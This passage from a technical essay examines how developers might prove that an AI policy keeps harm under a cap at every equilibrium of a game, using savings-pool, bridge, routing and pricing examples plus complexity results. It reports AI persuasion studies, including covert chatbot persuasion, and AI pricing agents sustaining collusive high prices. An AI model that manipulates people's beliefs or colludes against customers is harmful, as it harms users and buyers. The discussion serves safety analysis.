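Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences change. They find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI should often do nothing. A cap on harm avoids part of this problem, because developers can define a failed savings pool as harm without deciding which version of Bob is right about his interests. But developers still have to know which preferences he will act on, because an equilibrium calculated for the original Bob may not describe Bob the conspiracy theorist.

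Suppose the AI that runs the savings pool also sends messages to the savers. A message that convinces one saver that the other is about to leave does no harm at a fee of 6, because waiting is still the better response. But if a message convinces both savers that anyone left behind will owe 2 towards the pool's debts, each expects −2 from waiting during a run and −1 from leaving. A run is then an equilibrium again, although the fee hasn't changed. To cover this, *d* has to include the largest change that the AI's messages could cause.

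Experiments on AI persuasion suggest that this change can be large when people discuss a subject at length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, the AI models moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the questions and prepared for them.

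The AI was also better at persuading people to give real money. When people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to an AI model raised donations by about 21p over an unrelated chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised them by about 7p. This is closer to a change in payoffs than a shift on an opinion scale is, because people gave up money.

The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. This fading would do little to protect the savings pool, because a run could be over within hours.

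Persuasion is much weaker when an AI mentions a subject only in passing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For one group, it argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from zero and would be about 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

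One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered it. More exposure might not have made the chatbot much more persuasive, though. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

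A general-purpose assistant that says little about savings may therefore need only a small allowance in *d*. But an AI that runs a savings pool and answers questions about it will discuss savings in almost every conversation, so the results for open persuasion are more relevant to it.

Neither experiment provides a value for *d*, because neither measured payoffs. *d* also has to cover the largest change in any player's payoffs, not the average, and the average change can be small even when some people's preferences reverse completely. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

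Developers can limit the problem by restricting what the AI may say about the choices in the game and by including its messages in *p*. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, where outside auditors can look for it. But audits of the pool's own AI would not cover a chatbot run by the rival fund.

### Proofs that need only a sign

Some proofs depend on which of two options people prefer (the sign of the payoff difference) but not on how strongly they prefer it (the size of the difference).

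The proof for the savings pool requires only that each saver prefers waiting, whatever the other does. During a run at a fee of 6, a saver who leaves ends up owing 1, while one who waits owes nothing. Anyone who prefers more money to less will wait, whether a debt of 1 would be trivial or ruinous for them. So developers don't need to know how much the savers value money or how they feel about risk.

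The sign of a payoff difference is also easier to learn from behaviour than its size. In the example from Barbara and colleagues, a player who always chooses the second action reveals that it is at least as good as the alternative, but almost nothing about the size of the difference. If developers staged runs with real money and savers consistently waited, that would be evidence for the sign the developers need.

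The sign could still be wrong. A saver might pay 1 to stop worrying, or might have been persuaded that waiting is dangerous. A higher fee makes a wrong sign less likely, since the same saver would have to pay 10 at a fee of 15. Developers then only need to be confident that no other motive is worth as much as *f* − 5 to a saver, which is easier than estimating each motive precisely.

In the bridge example, getting the signs of the payoff differences right is not enough to guarantee safety. Each driver goes half the time in the random equilibrium because of the exact sizes of the payoffs. If going is really worth 0.1 more than the model assumes in every case, and waiting 0.1 less, each driver still prefers to go when the other waits and to wait when the other goes, so the signs are unchanged. But each driver now goes 55 per cent of the time, and the cars meet on 30.25 per cent of trips, which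 is above the 30 per cent cap. Graber's threshold for attacks by AI agents also depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

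## When the worst equilibrium is too bad for the guarantee to say anything

A proof can be correct and rest on an accurate model of people but still be useless, because the equilibrium set may include nearly everything people could do. A bound is *vacuous* when it allows nearly as much harm as a bound proved for all behaviour, which needs no model of what people want. In the savings pool, the bound for all behaviour is a 100 per cent failure rate, so the developers would learn almost nothing more from an all-equilibria bound of 95 per cent.

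Assuming the pool opens only once, the only equilibrium at a fee of 6 is for both savers to wait, so the pool seems far from this problem.

### What changes when the pool reopens

Suppose the same two savers come back every period and remember what happened before. In each period, they get 10 each if both wait and −1 each if both leave. If only one leaves, that saver gets 2 and the other gets 0.

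Leaving is a dominated action within one period but not over many, because what one saver does today can affect what the other does tomorrow. Suppose both savers leave for nine periods, wait in the tenth, and then repeat the cycle. If either deviates, they start again from the first of the nine bad periods.

A saver who waits in the first period gets 0 instead of −1, but then has to start the pattern over. This delay is a loss if the pattern is worth more than nothing, which requires savers to value money next period at about 98 per cent or more of money now. Restarting later in the pattern is a bigger loss, because the good period is closer. In the tenth period, leaving pays 2 instead of 10. So if savers are this patient, neither gains by deviating, and the pattern is an equilibrium in which the pool fails nine times in ten.

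The same reasoning gives the worst case. If the pool fails in a share *x* of periods and both savers wait in the rest, each gets on average

−*x* + 10(1 − *x*) = 10 − 11*x*.

Each saver can secure 0 by always waiting, so neither will accept a negative average, and *x* can't exceed 10/11. For any share below 10/11 the average is positive, and the threat to start again stops patient savers from deviating. Periods in which only one saver leaves can't raise the limit, because they pay the two savers 2 in total, compared with 20 when both wait. Reopening the pool therefore raises the worst-case failure rate from zero to just under 91 per cent.

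This is an instance of the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version in which players would really carry out their threats. If two players are patient enough, every pair of average payoffs that the game can produce is the result of some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other can hold them to. In the proof, if either player deviates, both hold each other's payoffs down for a fixed number of periods and then return to the original pattern. If anyone deviates during the punishment, it starts again. In the savings pool, both players punish by leaving.

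Raising the fee lowers the limit only slowly. With a fee of *f*, the limit is 10/(5 + *f*), so meeting the 10 per cent cap requires a fee of 95. A saver who withdrew to pay a hospital bill would then owe 87.

Repeating the game does less damage in the bridge example. A driver who goes at random a quarter of the time can secure an average of 1.5 a day, whatever the other driver does. Two drivers who take turns going first average 2.5 each, and they get 0 when they meet in the middle. Because each can secure 1.5 alone, they will accept meeting on just under 40 per cent of trips at most.

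| | Worst equilibrium, one encounter | Worst equilibrium, same patient pair every period | All behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings pool at a fee of 6 | 0 | just under 91% | 100% |
| Bridge | 25% | just under 40% | 100% |

The two games differ in how much people can guarantee themselves compared with what they get when things go well. A saver can't guarantee themselves anything, so the prospect of an occasional payoff of 10 will make them tolerate many bad outcomes.

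The theorem also has exceptions when there are more than two players. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with three players who always receive the same payoff, 1 if all three make the same choice and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can keep the third player's payoff at 0 by choosing differently from each other, but then they get 0 too. In every equilibrium with credible threats, each player's average payoff is at least 1/4.

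People also have to find out about a deviation before they can punish it. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) studies which networks of players allow a folk theorem to hold. In the savings pool, each saver can tell from their own payoff what the other did, but among thousands of strangers, one person's deviation may go unnoticed.

### Where worst-case bounds are informative

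Computer scientists have proved useful bounds on the worst equilibrium in many games, especially games about traffic. They usually measure the *price of anarchy*, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost any pattern of behaviour could achieve.

The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. A thousand drivers choose between two roads. The wide road always takes one minute, and the narrow road takes *x*/1000 minutes when *x* drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it, and the trips take 1,000 minutes in total. If half the drivers took each road, the total would be 500 + 250 = 750 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 1,000/750, or 4/3. No road network has a higher ratio if delays grow linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic.

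When each driver has a noticeable effect on the others, the worst ratio for linear delays is 5/2. For example, suppose three couriers each have a short route of two streets and a long route of three, and a street takes as many minutes as there are couriers on it. The short routes don't overlap, so if everyone takes theirs, each courier needs 2 minutes. The long routes overlap, and if everyone takes theirs, each needs 5 minutes. A courier who switched alone to the short route would share one street with two others and the other with one, which also takes 3 + 2 = 5 minutes, so nobody gains by switching and the slow pattern is an equilibrium.

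*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) shows that many such bounds follow from one short argument. Let *C* be the total cost at an equilibrium and *C\** the lowest possible total cost.

1. At an equilibrium, no driver would save time by switching alone to the route they would have in the best pattern. So *C* is at most the sum of what each driver's trip would cost after such a switch.
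2. With linear delays, that sum is at most (5/3)*C\** + (1/3)*C*.
3. So (2/3)*C* is at most (5/3)*C\**, and *C* is at most (5/2)*C\**.

For the couriers, *C* is 15 and *C\** is 6, and the sum in the second step is 15, the most the inequality allows. Roughgarden calls a game *smooth* if it satisfies an inequality of this form, possibly with other numbers. *Learning in Games* (2016) notes that the numbers 1 and 1/4 work when there are many drivers and each has a negligible effect on traffic. The same steps then give a bound of 4/3 on *C*/*C\**.

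The inequality holds for every pattern of traffic, not just equilibria. The argument uses equilibrium only in its first step, and it still works if that step is true on average over time. A person's *regret* is how much better they would have done by always taking the single best action, given what the others actually did. Roughgarden proves that if every driver's average regret shrinks towards zero, as it does under several simple rules for learning from experience, the average total cost ends up within the same 5/2 limit, even if traffic never settles.

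Widening the set of equilibria usually makes the worst one worse. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes the worry that games have far too many correlated equilibria to say anything interesting about them, but points out that smoothness removes this worry for the price of anarchy. The bound also survives small mistakes. If drivers tolerate routes up to 10 per cent slower than their best alternative, Roughgarden's formula raises the limit from 2.5 to about 2.9. But some games aren't smooth. When people decide which links of a network to build, one person's switch may disconnect the network and make everyone's costs infinite, so the smoothness inequality can't hold.

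Low regret would also keep the savings pool from failing often. In the pattern where the pool fails nine times in ten, each saver averages 0.1. A saver who had always waited, while the other made the same moves, would have averaged 1. A person who learns from such comparisons would stop leaving. At a fee of 6, leaving always pays at least 1 less than waiting, so the share of periods in which the pool fails can't exceed a saver's average regret. But these comparisons ignore how the other saver would have reacted. Patient savers who expect to be punished for waiting may keep to the pattern despite their regret, so the bound doesn't cover them.

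A price of anarchy is a ratio, while a safety specification sets a fixed cap on harm. Pigou's drivers have a ratio of 4/3 whether the cap is 1,000 minutes, which they would meet, or 900, which they would break. To use the ratio in a safety proof, developers also need an upper limit on the best achievable cost. The cost must also measure the harm they care about, and these bounds usually count only the players' own costs. The ratio doesn't help when the best achievable harm is zero, as in the savings pool, because proving that the ratio is finite would then require proving that no equilibrium does any harm, which is what the developers set out to prove.

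### Sellers who collude through AI agents

Harmful equilibria in the savings pool are bad for the savers themselves, but in a market they can be very good for the sellers, because the customers bear the harm. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies *N* sellers of identical goods, most of whom leave their pricing to AI agents. In every round, each seller sets a price between 0 and 1. All customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price share them. The goods cost nothing to produce.

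If the sellers meet once, competition pushes the price close to 0. Over many rounds, however, approximate equilibria exist at every price from 0 to 1. For example, all the sellers can charge 1 and threaten to charge 0 forever if anyone undercuts them. If harm means high prices, a bound that holds at every equilibrium is vacuous, because it has to cover the one where every seller charges 1.

Collina and colleagues ask what happens if one seller stops using an AI agent and sets prices by hand. They assume that the other agents keep the strategies they had at the equilibrium, and that the human prices with vanishing regret. The price can then stay as high as about

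(ln *N* + 1)/*N*,

which is 85 per cent of the maximum with two sellers, 33 per cent with ten and 5.6 per cent with a hundred.

A short argument shows why it can't stay much higher. Suppose the human earns *c* per round on average. With almost no regret, no fixed price *p* would have earned much more than *c*. But a seller charging *p* wins the whole market whenever all the others charge more, so the others can all charge more than *p* in at most about a share *c*/*p* of rounds. Adding this up over all prices limits the average market price to *c* + *c* ln(1/*c*). At equilibrium, the seller couldn't have earned noticeably more by hand than with the AI agent, which limits *c*. All the sellers together earn at most 1 per round, so the one who earned least got at most 1/*N*, and setting *c* to 1/*N* gives the formula. A seller who earned no more than the median got at most 2/*N*, which less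 than doubles the limit.

The result can fail if the human replaces the seller who earned the most. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which one seller always charges just under 1, while the others charge 1 and threaten only each other. If a human replaces the seller charging just under 1, the price stays near 1 no matter how many sellers there are.

With several humans, the result is stronger. If *M* sellers price by hand with vanishing regret, the price is at most about *M*/*e*^(*M* − 1) of the maximum, or 74 per cent for two humans and 9 per cent for five. This bound requires no assumption about what the AI agents do.

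The single-human result also holds under a much weaker notion of equilibrium, which Collina and colleagues call an *adoption equilibrium*. This requires only that each seller does at least as well with the AI agent as by pricing by hand, which is all the proof uses. The result no longer holds if the agents find out which seller is human and form a new equilibrium among themselves, because the price can then stay near 1 for any number of sellers. Collina and colleagues think that language-model agents may become able to adapt in this way as they improve.

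Laboratory evidence on mixed markets is suggestive. Collina and colleagues report that experiments by Hans-Theo Normann and Martin Sternberg and by Tobias Werner found higher prices when more sellers used AI agents, and that Andreas Schauer and Daniel Schnurr found that mixed markets can have lower prices than all-human ones. The theorem leaves out differences in products and costs, and customers who don't always pick the cheapest seller.

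### Ways to get a better bound

Developers can narrow the behaviour the proof covers, but each way of doing so adds an assumption or makes the system less useful.

Setting a final period does not help by itself. Suppose the savings pool opens exactly twice. Each saver plans to leave the first time and wait the second time, unless the other waited the first time, in which case they leave again. Following the plan pays −1 + 10 = 9. A saver who instead waits the first time gets 0, then at most 0 the second time. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which the pool fails half the time.

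The threat isn't credible, though, because carrying it out in the last period would lower the saver's payoff by at least 1. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which the players' strategies form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. Both savers then wait in the last period whatever has happened before. Since nothing they do in the second-to-last period can change that, they wait in that period too. The same argument applies to each earlier period, back to the first, for any known number of periods.

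This argument depends on the savers being certain of each other's payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in a long two-player game with a fixed end, a very small chance that a player has different payoffs can restore approximately the whole set of equilibria from the endless game. A margin for small payoff errors does not cover this, because the rare player's payoffs may be nothing like the modelled ones. Allowing for decisions that are only approximately optimal also weakens the argument. Collina and colleagues chose approximate equilibria partly because exact ones rule out collusion in games with a fixed end, even though high prices persist in simulations and real markets.

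A fixed end can also destroy cooperation that everyone wants, which is why *Refundable Deposits* (2026) studies ways to restore it. Impatience protects the savings pool only if it is extreme. Savers can sustain failures in every other period even if they value money next period at a tenth of money now. Waiting is the sole equilibrium only when they value it at less than an eleventh.

**Excluding implausible equilibria.** Developers could exclude every equilibrium that all players like less than some other one. Two savers who break their pool nine times in ten would both be better off if they agreed to stop, and in the savings pool this rule leaves only waiting. Among colluding sellers, the rule would keep the high prices and might exclude the low ones. The rule also conflicts with the experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which groups drifted to the equilibrium that was worst for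 everyone.

Another option is to allow only threats to return to an equilibrium of the one-period game. In the savings pool, that equilibrium is for both savers to wait, which is no punishment, so the bad patterns disappear. But real savers can make harsher threats. Once developers exclude equilibria that people could sustain, the proof depends on predicting which equilibrium people will choose, and it can fail in the same way as a proof that relied on local custom at the bridge.

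Instead of proving a policy safe at every equilibrium, developers could estimate how likely each equilibrium is and cap the average harm. Suppose the savings pool opens once, with no exit fee. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a run and the savers otherwise wait, the pool meets the 10 per cent cap, and a saver with a hospital bill keeps the full 8.

That estimate is hard to obtain. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that one might argue for or against an equilibrium by considering what kind of irrational player it would take to support it, but this only gives a reason to doubt some equilibria and doesn't produce a number. Frequencies from past policies are open to the Lucas critique, and a rival fund could spread rumours to make a run more likely once it could profit from doing so. The average also hides the risk that many pools fail together. If a thousand pools each have a 5 per cent chance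 of a run and the same news sets off all of them, the average is 50 failures, but the likely outcomes are none or a thousand.

Suppose the AI monitors the pool and closes it for nine periods after every failure. The pool then fails in at most one period in ten over the long run, whatever the savers do, so developers can prove the bound without any theory of equilibrium. In the worst case, though, savers have no pool nine-tenths of the time, and any two people willing to lose a little money can close it. The policy also doesn't prevent the first failure, which matters if a single failure is a disaster.

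Like a backup controller, the fallback changes the game and has to be part of *p*. *Repeated Games With Intervention* (2011) studies systems in which a device watches users and responds to their actions, and finds that adding the device can enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs. This helps a designer who wants to make a particular good outcome possible, but the new equilibria may include harmful ones.

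In the pricing example, regulators could monitor regret instead of prices. Collina and colleagues suggest it may help to audit the lower-earning sellers and require them to price with low regret, because one such seller is enough to bring the price down in a large market. The auditors would need each seller's record of prices and sales, and by the time that record was long enough to show regret, customers would already have paid the high prices.

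## How hard it is to check every equilibrium

The fifth premise is that the verifier can prove that the bound holds at every equilibrium with the time and computing power available. For the savings pool, this takes a few lines of arithmetic, but larger games can require more time or computing power than the verifier has. The verifier has to show that no equilibrium breaks the cap, so finding one that meets it is not enough.

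Once someone has found a harmful equilibrium, anyone can confirm it by checking that no player would gain by switching. Showing that none exists is harder, because a search that stops early could have missed one. For two players, one complete method goes through every choice of which actions each player uses with positive probability. The calculation for each choice is simple, but the number of choices grows quickly. There are 9 when each player has two actions, as in the savings pool, about a million with ten actions each, and more than 10³⁰ with fifty.

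Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input.

| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size |
| NP | Every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time |
| coNP | Every "no" answer has such a proof |
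| P^NP | A computer can solve them in polynomial time if it can consult a solver for NP problems |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps not quickly |
| 2EXPTIME | The number of steps may grow roughly as fast as 2^(2^*n*) for an input of size *n* |
| Undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer in every case |

A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. No polynomial-time method can solve an NP-hard or coNP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Deciding whether a policy is safe at every equilibrium is often a coNP problem, because a single harmful equilibrium is enough to prove the policy unsafe.

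### Games written as tables

Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to tell whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm strengthened several of Gilboa and Zemel's results in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002), using one construction that turns any logical formula into a game.

The formula has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true or B is false". Deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause is a standard NP-complete problem. In the game, each of two players either makes a statement about one variable (such as "A is true"), names a variable, names a clause, or opts out.

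- Two statements pay 1 each if they are compatible and −2 each if they contradict each other.
- Naming a variable pays 2 against a statement about some other variable, but 2 − *n* against a statement about that one. Naming a clause pays 2 against a statement that doesn't help to satisfy it, and 2 − *n* against one that does.
- Opting out pays 1 against any other action and 0 against another player who opts out.
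- Every other combination pays −2 to a player who has not opted out.

Both players opting out is always an equilibrium. If some assignment satisfies the formula, there is another, in which both players choose at random among the assignment's *n* statements. These statements never contradict each other, so each player gets 1. A player who named a variable instead would get 2 − *n* one time in *n* and 2 otherwise, which averages 1. Naming a clause would average no more than 1, because at least one of the *n* statements satisfies it. So neither player gains by switching. If the assignment left a clause unsatisfied, naming that clause would always give 2, and both players would switch to it. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the game has no other equilibria.

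Suppose harm occurs whenever neither player opts out. The worst-case probability of harm is 100 per cent if the formula can be satisfied and zero if it can't. A verifier that could estimate this probability in polynomial time, even to within 40 percentage points, would therefore solve an NP-complete problem. Conitzer and Sandholm also show that it is NP-hard to tell whether a particular player ever uses a particular action in equilibrium. Developers would want to know this about an action like leaving the pool. Both results hold even with only two players who have identical options and payoffs.

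Hardness results describe the worst case, so they rule out only a verifier that is both correct and fast on every game. Modern programs solve many very large logic problems of this kind quickly, and a game from a real application may have far more structure than one built to encode a formula.

Checking a slightly wider set of behaviour can reduce the work. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every equilibrium of a two-player game has a simple approximate equilibrium close to it, in which each player chooses at random from a fairly short list of actions. A verifier can check all of these simple equilibria instead, in a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of actions but much more slowly than an exponential. A game with 100 actions still has far too many to check if the approximation must be close.

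With many players, even writing down the table is hard. Thirty savers who can each leave or wait have more than a billion combinations of actions, so developers would need a more compact description. *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) proves that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises is NP-complete, even under severe restrictions on the players' strategies. The problem is harder still for *strong* equilibria, in which no group can gain by deviating together.

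### Choosing a policy against the worst equilibrium

Developers also have to find a policy worth verifying. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) studies a leader who commits to a strategy, after which several followers settle into an equilibrium without randomising. If the leader's strategy is fixed, a computer can easily find the equilibrium that is worst for the leader by testing every cell of the payoff table. Choosing the strategy that does best against the worst equilibrium is NP-hard with two followers. With three or more, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within any polynomial factor of the best one, unless P = NP.

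The problem is hard because the leader must plan for the worst equilibrium. If the followers always chose the equilibrium the leader likes best, the leader could find the ideal strategy in polynomial time. In the proof for two followers, each of the leader's *r* actions has its own equilibrium, which exists whenever the leader uses that action often enough. By changing how often it uses each action, the leader can create any of 2^*r* − 1 different sets of equilibria. Some pairs of equilibria are disastrous together, so the leader has to find a large set that contains no such pair. This is the same problem as finding a large group of people in a social network who are all strangers, which is NP-complete.

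There may also be no best policy. In one of Coniglio and colleagues' examples, the leader's payoff climbs towards 7.5 as the probability of one action rises towards one half. At exactly one half, a second equilibrium appears and the worst-case payoff drops to 1. Similarly, there is no lowest safe exit fee, because every fee above 5 is safe but 5 itself is not.

In practice, exact methods have been limited to small games. *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* (Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti, 2017) lets followers randomise and gives exact solutions for games with three players and nine actions each, assuming the followers choose the leader's favourite equilibrium. For the worst equilibrium, it offers only a heuristic.

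### Rational verification

The closest formal match to an all-equilibria guarantee is *rational verification*, a branch of computer science that extends model checking. In model checking, a program examines every possible run of a system to check whether it meets a specification. In Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues' *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), every agent in the system has a goal, and the verifier considers only runs that could arise from a Nash equilibrium. Their tool, the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), takes a model of the agents, their goals and a claim, and checks whether the claim is true at some equilibrium or at every one. It can also check whether an equilibrium exists. Users write the goals and the claim in linear temporal logic, which can express statements such as "the pool never fails" or "every request eventually gets an answer".

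These methods use the same reasoning that gave the worst case for the reopened savings pool. A run can occur at an equilibrium if every player gets at least as much from it as they could secure by deviating and then being punished by everyone else. The verifier works out what each player could secure from each point in the game, then searches for a harmful run that gives every player at least that much.

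For goals and claims in full temporal logic, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with input size. For example, the function 2^(2^*n*) is about 4 billion when *n* is 5 and 18 quintillion when *n* is 6. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem becomes much easier when goals and specifications are simpler. One simplification is to write them in GR(1), a restricted logic for statements of the form "if these events keep recurring, so do those". Another is to have each player maximize its long-run average payoff.

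| What players want | How developers describe the failure | Complexity of finding a harmful equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A goal in full temporal logic | Full temporal logic | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| A goal in GR(1) | Full temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| The highest average payoff | Full temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| The highest average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |
| A goal in GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players |

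Gutierrez and colleagues state these results for the question of whether some equilibrium has a given property. To verify safety, developers can use the failure as that property, and the policy is safe at every equilibrium if the answer is no. For the last two rows, they then have to express the failure itself in GR(1), which is possible for a failure such as "the pool keeps failing forever."

The framework assumes that players don't randomise, so on the bridge it would consider only the two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other waits. The cars never meet in either, so the verifier would approve a cap of 10 per cent that the random equilibrium breaks. The framework also assumes that everyone can see everything that happens, but people who deal with an AI system usually know things that others don't. With more than two players and some hidden information, the problem becomes undecidable.

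### Verifying a fixed policy

EVE's agents are all players with goals. In *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) add a leader whose strategy is fixed in advance, like an AI's policy, and ask whether every rational response to it meets a specification. The players take turns moving around a network of situations. The leader's strategy is a program with finite memory, and it may leave some choices open, so one proof can cover a family of policies. They merge the program with the game so that the leader has no decisions left to make, then check every equilibrium among the other players.

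In most of the games studied, a computer can check in polynomial time whether a given pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium. Checking that a specification holds at every equilibrium is much harder, and how much harder depends on what the players want.

| What each player wants | Every Nash equilibrium | Every subgame perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| To win, where winning depends on which situations keep recurring | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
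| To reach a target as soon as possible | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The highest long-run average payoff | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| The highest total payoff, with later payoffs counting for less | At least as hard as an open problem | At least as hard as an open problem |
| To keep a running balance from ever falling below zero | Undecidable | Undecidable |

In the last row, the players aim only to avoid bankruptcy, but a balance can grow without limit, so it can store a number of any size. With a few such balances, the players' moves can imitate any computer program. Deciding whether a harmful equilibrium exists would then mean deciding whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. For subgame perfect equilibria, two players besides the leader are enough to make the problem undecidable.

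The open problem in the row above asks whether a sequence whose terms are each one of two given numbers can add up to exactly a given target, when each successive term is shrunk by a further constant factor. Nobody knew an algorithm for it when Brice and colleagues wrote their paper. People discount the future, so that row describes them better than the row about long-run averages, which assumes unlimited patience.

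Brice and colleagues do have procedures that are guaranteed to finish for one answer but not the other. When players discount the future, one procedure will eventually confirm that a safe policy is safe, but it may run forever if the policy is unsafe. For running balances and Nash equilibria, a search will eventually find a harmful equilibrium if there is one, but it may never finish if there isn't. Developers who want a proof of safety are better off in the first case.

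### When there is no equilibrium to check

Brice and colleagues also deal with the case where no equilibrium exists. Some games with long-run average payoffs have no subgame perfect equilibrium, so any claim about all of their equilibria is vacuously true. In one example, the leader always gets 0, yet its strategy passes a test that requires a payoff above 1 at every equilibrium. They call this the "temptation of chaos", because a leader could pass the test by making rational responses impossible.

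They repair the problem by considering only responses that are as rational as possible. The verifier finds the smallest slack for which an approximate equilibrium exists, then requires the specification to hold at every approximate equilibrium with that slack. They prove that a smallest slack always exists in these games. In the example it is 1, and the leader's strategy then fails, as it should. The repaired problem is P^NP-complete, because the verifier must call an NP solver repeatedly to narrow down the slack before it can check the specification.

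The contest in which two people type whole numbers illustrates the repair. If a tie splits the money equally, someone always gets at most half the money on average and could get almost all of it by typing a large enough number. Approximate equilibria therefore exist only if the slack is at least half the money. When it is exactly half, both people typing 7 is an approximate equilibrium, for example.

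An all-equilibria guarantee, as defined earlier, would reject such a policy. Rejecting it seems wiser than using the repair when the smallest slack is large, because people who are giving up half the money aren't close to having settled down. When the slack is small, the repair makes little difference, since developers who allow for mistakes and payoff errors already check approximate equilibria.

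### Games that are easier to check

Some kinds of game allow a fast check of every equilibrium. Developers choose the policy, so they can favour policies that create such games, though they may have to give up a better policy that is harder to verify.

**Dominated actions.** For each action, the verifier looks for another that is better for the player whatever the other players do. If it finds one, the first action is dominated and the verifier deletes it. It then repeats the process on the smaller game, because deleting some actions may make others dominated. This never removes an equilibrium, so if everything that remains is safe, every equilibrium is safe. In the savings pool at a fee of 6, two comparisons for each saver are enough. In a pool of 1,000 savers where payoffs depend only on how many others leave, each saver needs 1,000 comparisons, even though the other savers have 2⁹⁹⁹ combinations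 of actions. The method may also remove very few actions, as on the bridge, where it removes only turning back.

**The worst correlated equilibrium.** When the table is small enough to write down, a computer can find the worst correlated equilibrium by linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of actions. On the bridge, once turning back is no longer an option, let *a* be the probability that both drivers go, *b* that only the northbound driver goes, *c* that only the southbound driver goes, and *d* that both wait.

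A northbound driver whose signal says to go must do at least as well by going as by waiting. Going contributes 3*b* to their average payoff and waiting contributes 2*a* + *b*, so *b* must be at least *a*. The same reasoning for the southbound driver shows that *c* must be at least *a*. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, 3*a* can't exceed 1, so the cars meet on at most a third of trips. The constraints on drivers whose signal says to wait don't lower this limit.

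The bound covers all Nash equilibria, but it can cause false alarms, as it would on the bridge under the 30 per cent cap. A fixed slack keeps the constraints linear, so the same technique covers mistakes and payoff errors. The technique works less well with many players. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2008 that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard for several common kinds of game with compact descriptions, and finding the worst one is the same kind of problem.

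In games with **strategic complements**, an action becomes more attractive as more people take it. Leaving the savings pool is an example, because the payoff from leaving, relative to staying, rises by 7 if the other saver leaves. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that such games have a highest and a lowest equilibrium, with all the others in between. If harm rises as more people take the action, the verifier only has to check the highest.

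To find the equilibrium in which the most people take the action, the verifier assumes that everybody takes it and then lets them respond. Suppose a pool has 100 savers, and saver number *k* leaves only if at least *k* others do. If everyone leaves, saver 100 sees only 99 others leaving, so he waits. Saver 99 then sees only 98 others leaving and waits too, and so on until nobody leaves. The only equilibrium is for all of them to wait. If saver 40 instead needs only 39 others, the process stops with savers 1 to 40 leaving, and no equilibrium has more. The process takes at most 100 rounds, while checking every combination of actions would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

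On the bridge, each driver has less reason to go if the other goes. With two players, the verifier can reverse this by treating "go" as the higher action for one driver and "wait" as the higher action for the other. But the harm, which occurs when both cars go, then no longer rises with the players' actions, so checking the highest equilibrium would miss the one in which the drivers choose at random.

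**Strictly concave potentials.** A *potential* is a single function that rises whenever a player makes a switch that benefits them, so people who pursue their own interests all push it higher. If the function is strictly concave, it has only one peak. In *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2026) prove that a game with a strictly concave potential has a single equilibrium outcome when the players form a crowd in which each person has a negligible effect.

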